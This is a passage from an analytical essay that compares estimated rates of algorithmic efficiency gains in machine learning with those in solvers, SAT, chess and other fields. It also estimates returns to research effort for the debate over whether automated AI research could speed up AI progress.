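| One linear program, Grötschel's example | 1988–2003 | Solution of one planning model | 43,000 | 2.04 | 12 | None |
| Linear programs, Bixby | 1988–2004 | Optimal solution | 3,300 | 1.66 | 16 | None |
| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Optimal solution | 9 | 1.12 | 76 | None |
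| Mixed-integer programs, Bixby | 1991–2007 | Optimal solution | 29,000, chained | 1.90 | 13 | 1.30 if compared directly |
| Mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Optimal solution | 50 | 1.22 | 43 | 1.20–1.57, by treatment of unfinished runs |
| SAT, Fichte and colleagues | 2003–2019 | Problems solved in 900 seconds | 20–40, inferred | 1.21–1.26 | 36–44 | Up to 1.54 if hardware followed Moore's law |
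| Chess, Hippke | 2013–2021 | Playing strength | 32 | 1.54 | 19 | 1.1–2.1 over 25 years, by level of play |
| Discrete logarithms, Boudot and colleagues | 2016–2019 | One step, adjusted for problem size | 2.9 | 1.31–1.43 | 23–31 | Four years or three |
| Median textbook problem, Sherry and Thompson | To 2019 | Exact answer, a million items | Not applicable | 1.15 | 60 | 1.06–1.28, by input size |
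| Image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 79.1% top-5 accuracy | 44 | 1.72 | 15 | 1.6 if AlexNet stops early |
| Image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | 2012–2022 | Top-1 accuracy | Fitted rate | 2.5 | 9 | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Perplexity | 22,000, extrapolated over nine years | 2.8 | 8 | 1.5–64 (90%) |
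| Language models, Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, at the scale of 2023 | 3,360, extrapolated | 2.1 | 11 | 1.75–2.6, by scaling exponent |
| Language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent models | Combined benchmark score | Fitted rate | 6 | 4.6 | 2–50, across model families |

The discrete logarithm row stands in for factoring, since no one has timed old and new factoring programs on the same processors.

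Two further estimates for mixed-integer programs are close to the 1.90 but probably aren't independent of it. Hernandez and Brown found a doubling every 13 months over 21 years, or 1.90-fold a year, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from 1991 to 2015, or 1.76-fold a year. The first extends Bixby's chain of CPLEX comparisons with his results for Gurobi, and the second almost certainly does the same. Hernandez and Brown also put their estimate under the heading "linear programming", although it is for mixed-integer programs. The measured rate for linear programming since 2001 is 1.12-fold a year.

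### Changing one choice at a time

The tests start from the perplexity estimate for language models (2.8-fold) and the most recent rate for each older field. Chess is the fastest of the older fields, at 1.54-fold. Each row then changes one choice.

| Change | Machine learning | Older fields | Does machine learning still lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.12–1.54 | Yes |
| Linear programming before 2004 | 2.8 | 1.66 on average, 2.04 for one model | Yes for language models, doubtful for image classifiers |
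| Low end of the machine learning intervals | 1.4–1.5 | 1.12–1.54 | Over some fields, but not over chess |
| Small training runs | 1.3 | 1.12–1.54 | No |
| Model recipes without better data | 1.24 | 1.12–1.54 | No |
| Only results that old methods also reached | 1.7–4.1 | 1.22 for mixed-integer programs | Yes |

Linear programming has been a mature field since 2001. According to 2017 slides from Gurobi, practitioners consider it a solved problem, and slow linear programming is an obstacle in only about 2% of mixed-integer models. The years from 1988 to 2004, when commercial solvers were new, are a fairer match for machine learning since 2012. Language models still improved about twice as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as solvers did on the average linear program in those years. Image classifiers didn't clearly improve faster than solvers. Their rate of 1.72 from retrained networks is barely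 above the 1.66 for linear programs and below the 1.90 for mixed-integer programs, while their fitted rate of 2.5 is above both.

The low end of the interval for machine learning's rate of improvement differs between two versions of the same paper. In the preprint it is 1.8-fold a year, faster than everything in the older fields except the largest solver results. In the published version it is 1.5-fold, slightly below chess. Using the low end is a harsh test because it compares a pessimistic value for machine learning with central values for the other fields, and few of the older studies report an interval at all. The data can't rule out a tie with the faster of the older fields, but they make a tie with recent linear programming unlikely if the fitted equations are roughly right.

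The high estimates deserve just as much suspicion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the published intervals for pre-training span about 1.1- to 300-fold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote it, guesses 10-fold a year overall, but he points out that DeepSeek-V3 would then have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Better data and larger training runs might explain it, which is why the next two tests matter.

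**Small training runs.** At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20-fold from 2012 to 2023. That is no faster than discrete logarithms and slower than chess. But gains in the older fields also shrink on small problems, so a fair comparison makes the same change on both sides:

| Field | Small problem | Annual factor | Large problem | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
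| Language models | 10^16 FLOP | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 |
| Linear programs for airlifts | 2,953 constraints | 1.10 | 114,944 constraints | 1.70 |
| Chess over 25 years | Level of a 1994 PC | 1.1 | Level of a modern PC | 2.1 |
| Quadratic sieve to number field sieve | 100 digits | 0.90 | 250 digits | 1.75 |
| Median textbook problem | 1,000 items | 1.06 | 1 billion items | 1.28 |

When we compare small problems from each field, language models again improve fastest, but only by a little. When we compare large problems, they roughly tie with chess, and both estimates depend on long extrapolations. These comparisons are loose because the fields share no measure of size that would make a 100-digit number and a training run of 10^16 FLOP equally "small". Still, the table shows how someone could produce almost any ranking by comparing a large problem from one field with a small one from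 another.

**Recipes without data.** The September 2026 experiment that varied model recipes and datasets separately, Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a 3.7-fold gain from recipes in six years:

3.7^(1/6) = 1.24

The reported interval is 1.19 to 1.29, apparently one standard deviation each way. The experimenters expect the real uncertainty to be larger because they tuned few settings. If these figures are accurate, recipes improved about as fast as SAT solvers and recent mixed-integer solvers, and more slowly than chess engines.

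This test changes more than the data, though, because the runs were small and the first recipe was already a Transformer. The estimate from Gundlach and colleagues better shows the effect of holding only the data fixed, since they trained every model on the same text. Their estimate of 2.1-fold a year at the scale of 2023 is higher than every older entry in the common table, but only slightly higher than the 2.04 for the single linear program.

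Another approach is to divide the 2.8 by the contribution of data. Gundlach and colleagues cite *DataComp-LM* (2024), which found most older web datasets within a factor of three of each other in efficiency and claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. Over eleven years, those gains are 1.1- and 1.2-fold a year, which would leave 2.6 or 2.3 for algorithms. Dividing by the 1.51-fold gain that Dwarkesh reports for data would leave 1.9, but that probably removes too much, because the gains from data and recipes overlapped. Excluding data therefore narrows machine learning's lead, but eliminates it only for small training runs.

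The 2.8-fold yearly rate for language models includes an extrapolation to performance that old methods never reached, while the 1.22 for mixed-integer programs leaves out every problem that the old solvers couldn't finish. Koch and colleagues avoid such extrapolation because a researcher could obtain any speedup by adding more of these unfinished problems and raising the time limit. The language model paper has a few comparisons in which later models matched an earlier model's perplexity with less computation. Across the paper's two versions, these give 1.7- to 4.1-fold a year, depending on the earlier model, and retrained image classifiers give 1.7. Each rate rests on few models, but all are well above 1.22. Scoring unfinished integer programs at 100 times a one-day limit raises their rate to 1.57, still far below 2.8. Machine learning improved faster with or without the extrapolation, at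 least compared with solvers since 2001.

### Differences that no conversion removes

A linear program had the same best answer in 2020 as in 1988, and a solver can prove that it has found that answer. A language model has a statistical target, such as its average loss on a test text, and the test conditions can change. For example, context length, the amount of earlier text a model can use for each prediction, has grown. From two published scaling relations, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that longer contexts lowered loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. The paper counts longer contexts as a form of algorithmic progress. If they are instead treated as making the test easier, and the estimated rate falls in proportion, the annual factor drops from 2.8 to between 1.5 and 2.5. This issue doesn't arise for a solver, which gets the whole problem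 from the start.

Exact problems can also have little room left for improvement, as happened with many textbook problem families once an algorithm matched the proven lower bound. Machine learning researchers have no comparable bound on the computation needed to reach a given accuracy. A slow rate for sorting and a fast one for image classification may therefore reflect the two problems more than the people working on them.

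Better training data gives machine learning an advantage that the older fields lack, but the advantage has limits. The experimenters behind Dwarkesh's result note that most of their datasets are selected from the same collection of web pages, Common Crawl, and that better selection from a fixed collection can help only up to a point.

Running a solver answers one problem, whereas training produces a model that people can use many times, so running the trained model once is a closer counterpart to solving one problem. For image classifiers, the rate of improvement is similar either way. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to classify an image at AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold in five years, and at the accuracy of the later ResNet-50 it fell tenfold in three and a half. Those are gains of 1.8- and 1.9-fold a year, close to the 1.7-fold they found for training, though they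 had far fewer data points for running than for training.

Selection affects the rates for both machine learning and the other fields. Researchers could measure progress in linear programming, SAT and chess because companies, competitions and rating lists had kept records, and people tend to keep records where there is progress. Hernandez and Brown chose their machine learning tasks partly because people agreed that progress had been large, and they warn that other tasks, such as some kinds of reasoning, might show only small gains. Sherry and Thompson's textbook selection comes closest to avoiding this problem, and their median is among the lowest rates in the table. Comparing that median with the rate for language models therefore compares a typical problem with a well-known success. Nobody has made an equivalent selection for machine learning by listing tasks in advance and including those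 on which efficiency barely improved.

Hernandez and Brown suggest that AI and the fast-moving older fields are all optimisation problems that many people want solved. If so, chess and commercial solvers are the right comparison for language models, whose lead over them is much smaller than their lead over textbook algorithms.

### A checklist for comparative claims

Anyone who reads that AI algorithms improve faster than others can check the following:

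- Which older field, and which years? A lead over linear programming since 2001 is easy to show. A lead over solvers in the 1990s is not.
- Does each rate measure computation? Rating points, digits, prices and training samples all need a conversion, and the claim should say how its author did it.
- Did the old method ever reach the result in question? If not, find out how far the author extrapolated, and whether the other field got the same treatment.
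- How large were the problems or training runs on each side?
- Does the gain include better data? If so, look for a separate estimate for algorithms alone.
- Is the low end of the machine learning interval still above the other field's rate? Use the latest version of the paper.
- Who chose the tasks, and did they choose them before or after the progress happened?
- Did the two fields have similar research effort behind them?

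## Allowing for hardware growth and research effort

A field's algorithms may improve quickly because good ideas are easy to find, or because the field gets more people and faster computers every year. Yearly rates of improvement don't distinguish between these causes. After a rough adjustment for research effort, machine learning no longer leads. SAT solving has the highest estimate and chess the lowest. Theirs are the only two intervals that don't overlap, so most of the order is uncertain.

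### Hanson's puzzle

The economist Robin Hanson saw Grace's data before she published them in 2013, and noticed that algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as hardware, to within a factor of two. He found this odd. Computers had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and almost nothing else so widely useful had improved as much. The two are also made very differently. Huge companies develop hardware through internal research, while algorithms come from many small groups that watch and copy each other. He looked for a common cause:

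- Both technologies are digital, so people can reason about them formally. But many other digital technologies have improved much more slowly.
- Designers in both fields use software tools that keep getting better. But the usual accounts of either field don't give these tools much credit.
- Better algorithms may make each new generation of hardware possible. This didn't match what he had heard about chip development.
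- Better hardware may let researchers test more ideas. There may always be plenty of decent ideas that are too costly to try on existing computers. He thought this fitted best.
- Researchers may already know better algorithms that only pay off on larger computers. He added this one later.

The solver tests make the coincidence look even closer. Here are the annual factors for software and hardware, using measured computer speeds instead of Moore's law:

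| Problems | Years | Algorithms | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 1988–2004 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| Linear programs | 2001–2020 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 2001–2020 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

If hardware limits how many ideas researchers can test, algorithms should improve more slowly when hardware does. Hanson predicted such a slowdown for algorithms that run one step at a time, because single processors had stopped getting much faster, but expected parallel algorithms to keep improving. Progress in linear programming did slow along with processors, but the field was also mature by then. Many textbook algorithms stopped improving because they had reached a proven limit that doesn't depend on hardware.

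There is some evidence against the hypothesis. Software for discrete logarithms became 2.9 times as efficient in three or four years, while each processor core became only about 1.3 times as fast. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because researchers can run more experiments by using more machines. A proper test would need a record of how much computation researchers used for experiments, which few fields have.

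If the last explanation on the list is right, new algorithms should be little better than old ones on old computers. This is mostly wrong for SAT solving. On the 1999 computer, new solvers finished 92 problems on average, compared with 41 for old solvers. The explanation fits chess and language models better, because much of the gain there appears only with large amounts of computation.

Machine learning fits either of the hardware explanations. Developers increased training computation much faster than Moore's law, and the measured efficiency gains were also unusually fast. But the efficiency gains are hard to measure because the two increases happened together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, proposes giving researchers computing budgets at random, which would directly show how much computation contributes to new ideas.

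### Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research

The returns to research effort, written r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose researchers in a field have put in 1,000 person-years and then double that total by putting in another 1,000. If algorithms become four times as efficient during the second 1,000, efficiency has doubled twice, and r is 2. If they become only 1.41 times as efficient, r is 0.5.

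Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a model of innovation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, I is the research input at a given time and θ is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly progress gets harder as efficiency rises. The exponent λ sets how much extra input speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The returns are r = λ/β.

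If efficiency and input both grow steadily, the right-hand side of the equation must stay constant, so β times the growth rate of efficiency equals λ times the growth rate of input. This gives a shortcut:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

A field whose efficiency doubles every four years while its research input doubles every eight has an r of 2. If another field's efficiency doubles every year but its research input doubles every six months, its r is 0.5. Efficiency doubles four times as often in the second field, but each doubling of research input yields only half a doubling of efficiency, compared with two in the first.

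People mostly want these estimates for the debate on whether AI systems could accelerate their own development, the subject of Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Authors therefore focus on whether an estimate is above or below 1, but that threshold has no special meaning when comparing fields.

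### Estimates for five fields

| Field | Efficiency | Research input | Shortcut | Estimated r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Grew 55% a year | Tests of proposed changes per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months | Authors | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months | Authors | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
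| SAT solving | Doubled every 2 years | Authors | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years | Authors | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |

For chess, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength and daily counts from its public testing system, so they could estimate β and λ separately. For each of the other fields, they had only one average rate of progress, and they measured research effort by counting authors of relevant papers in the OpenAlex database. They updated a very broad prior for r, with a 90% range of 0.027 to 37.5, on that single rate. With so little data they couldn't check whether the model was right, so Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate the most weight.

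In chess, the shortcut gives nearly three times the full estimate, probably because the testing system was new. Daily tests grew by 23% a year, but the cumulative number of tests started near zero and at first grew much faster. The shortcut divides by 23%, so it understates how much the research input grew.

The chess estimate also depends on how many rating points a doubling of computation is worth. The conversion used here implies 99 points, but most tests of engines on modern computers fit 40 to 80. Because r is proportional to the logarithm of the efficiency gain, the same data would give an r of about 1.0 at 80 points per doubling and 1.4 at 60. The published interval doesn't include this uncertainty, so chess gives little reason to think r is below 1.

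The same study estimated an r of about 0.25 for the productivity of the whole US economy, which is lower than all five software estimates. But this comparison is weak, because the productivity data showed no statistically significant effect from the chosen measure of research input.

### Whether the order changes

Vision has the highest yearly rate of improvement, followed by reinforcement learning, chess, SAT solving and linear programming. SAT solving has the highest estimated returns, followed by reinforcement learning, vision, linear programming and chess. Using the shortcut for every field keeps SAT solving first but moves chess up to second and vision down to last.

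Vision loses its lead because its research community grew so fast. The shortcut figures imply that the number of vision authors doubled about every 13 months, compared with about every 8 years for SAT solving and 9.5 years for linear programming.

SAT solving's lead is also doubtful, even though its interval lies entirely above the one for chess. Its two-year doubling time is based on the tie in the time leap challenge and assumes that hardware followed Moore's law. Using measured processor speeds instead gives a doubling time of 36 to 44 months, which lowers the shortcut's result from 4.2 to between 2.3 and 2.8, about level with chess. The vision figure is just as sensitive to the doubling time, falling from 1.45 to 0.8 if efficiency doubled every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found.

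Later estimates also cover language models. Tadepalli lists revised figures from Ho and Whitfill of 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for vision (0.73 to 2.09). Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also in 2025, estimated 1.2 for vision (0.4 to 3.6). Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). This is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, divided by that of staff at AI companies, 0.86 a year. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate starts in April 2024.

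These figures put language models close to linear programming's 1.08, even though the yearly rates are 2.8 for language models and 1.12 for linear programming. Faster growth of research effort in AI could therefore explain most of the gap in yearly rates. But the interval for linear programming runs from 0.25 to 3.10, so the data are also consistent with either field having much higher returns than the other.

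### What counts as research input

Counting authors gives a student's first paper the same weight as a major solver release. It also misses work that companies don't publish, which matters a lot for commercial solvers and recent language models. Staff counts include people who do no research.

Measuring research effort narrowly or broadly can also change the result. For chess, a researcher could count only the people working on the best engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs. The narrow count usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from a smaller number, so it gives a lower r. Neither count captures ideas borrowed from other fields. Effort may also follow progress instead of causing it, if people join a field because it looks promising.

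*GATE* takes λ for AI research, about 0.4, from the chess study and describes it as the return to human labour. But the chess study's input, though the best measured, was a count of automated tests, which reflects computer time at least as much as human work. *GATE* then multiplies 0.4 by 0.35, because extra spending raises the amount of research labour less than proportionally. The result, 0.14, means that doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%.

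### Computation for experiments

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and is cited by Ho in Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

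Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure research input as an average of the growth rates of staff, experiment computation and the computation used to run AI researchers, weighted by spending. A forum's automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's article gives enough numbers for a rough version with the first two. All the growth rates are logarithmic:

1. Efficiency grew by 1.1 a year and staff by 0.85. Counting only staff, r is 1.1/0.85, or 1.3.
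2. Computation grew by 1.3 a year. With a weight of two-thirds on computation and one-third on staff, research input grew by 1.15.
3. Counting both, r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

If computation stays fixed and the number of researchers doubles, total input rises only 1.26-fold under these weights. The return to researchers alone is then a third of 0.96, or about 0.3. This calculation assumes that people and computers can partly replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily they can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and Tadepalli reports that their results range from easy replacement to none.

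The older fields need the same correction, so it wouldn't necessarily improve machine learning's relative position. The number of SAT authors doubled about every eight years, while processor speed doubled roughly every four, so counting computation would lower SAT solving's returns too. The size of the reduction depends on the share of research spending that went on computers.

### Gains from larger training runs

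Some measured progress requires no new research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year just because developers train larger models. Ho argues in the newsletter that existing estimates of r overstate the returns to research because they wrongly attribute such gains to researchers.

In a rough calculation, the perplexity study's 2.8-fold yearly gain and Tadepalli's growth rate for staff give an r of 1.2. If larger training runs accounted for 1.63-fold of the gain, researchers contributed the remaining 1.7-fold, and r falls to about 0.6. The correction is probably smaller for progress from better data, which may depend less on scale.

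Ho also thinks that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, whereas earlier estimates of r assumed 3-fold. If research input is unchanged, the faster rate roughly doubles r, because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, though Ho expects a several-fold increase. The two corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction.
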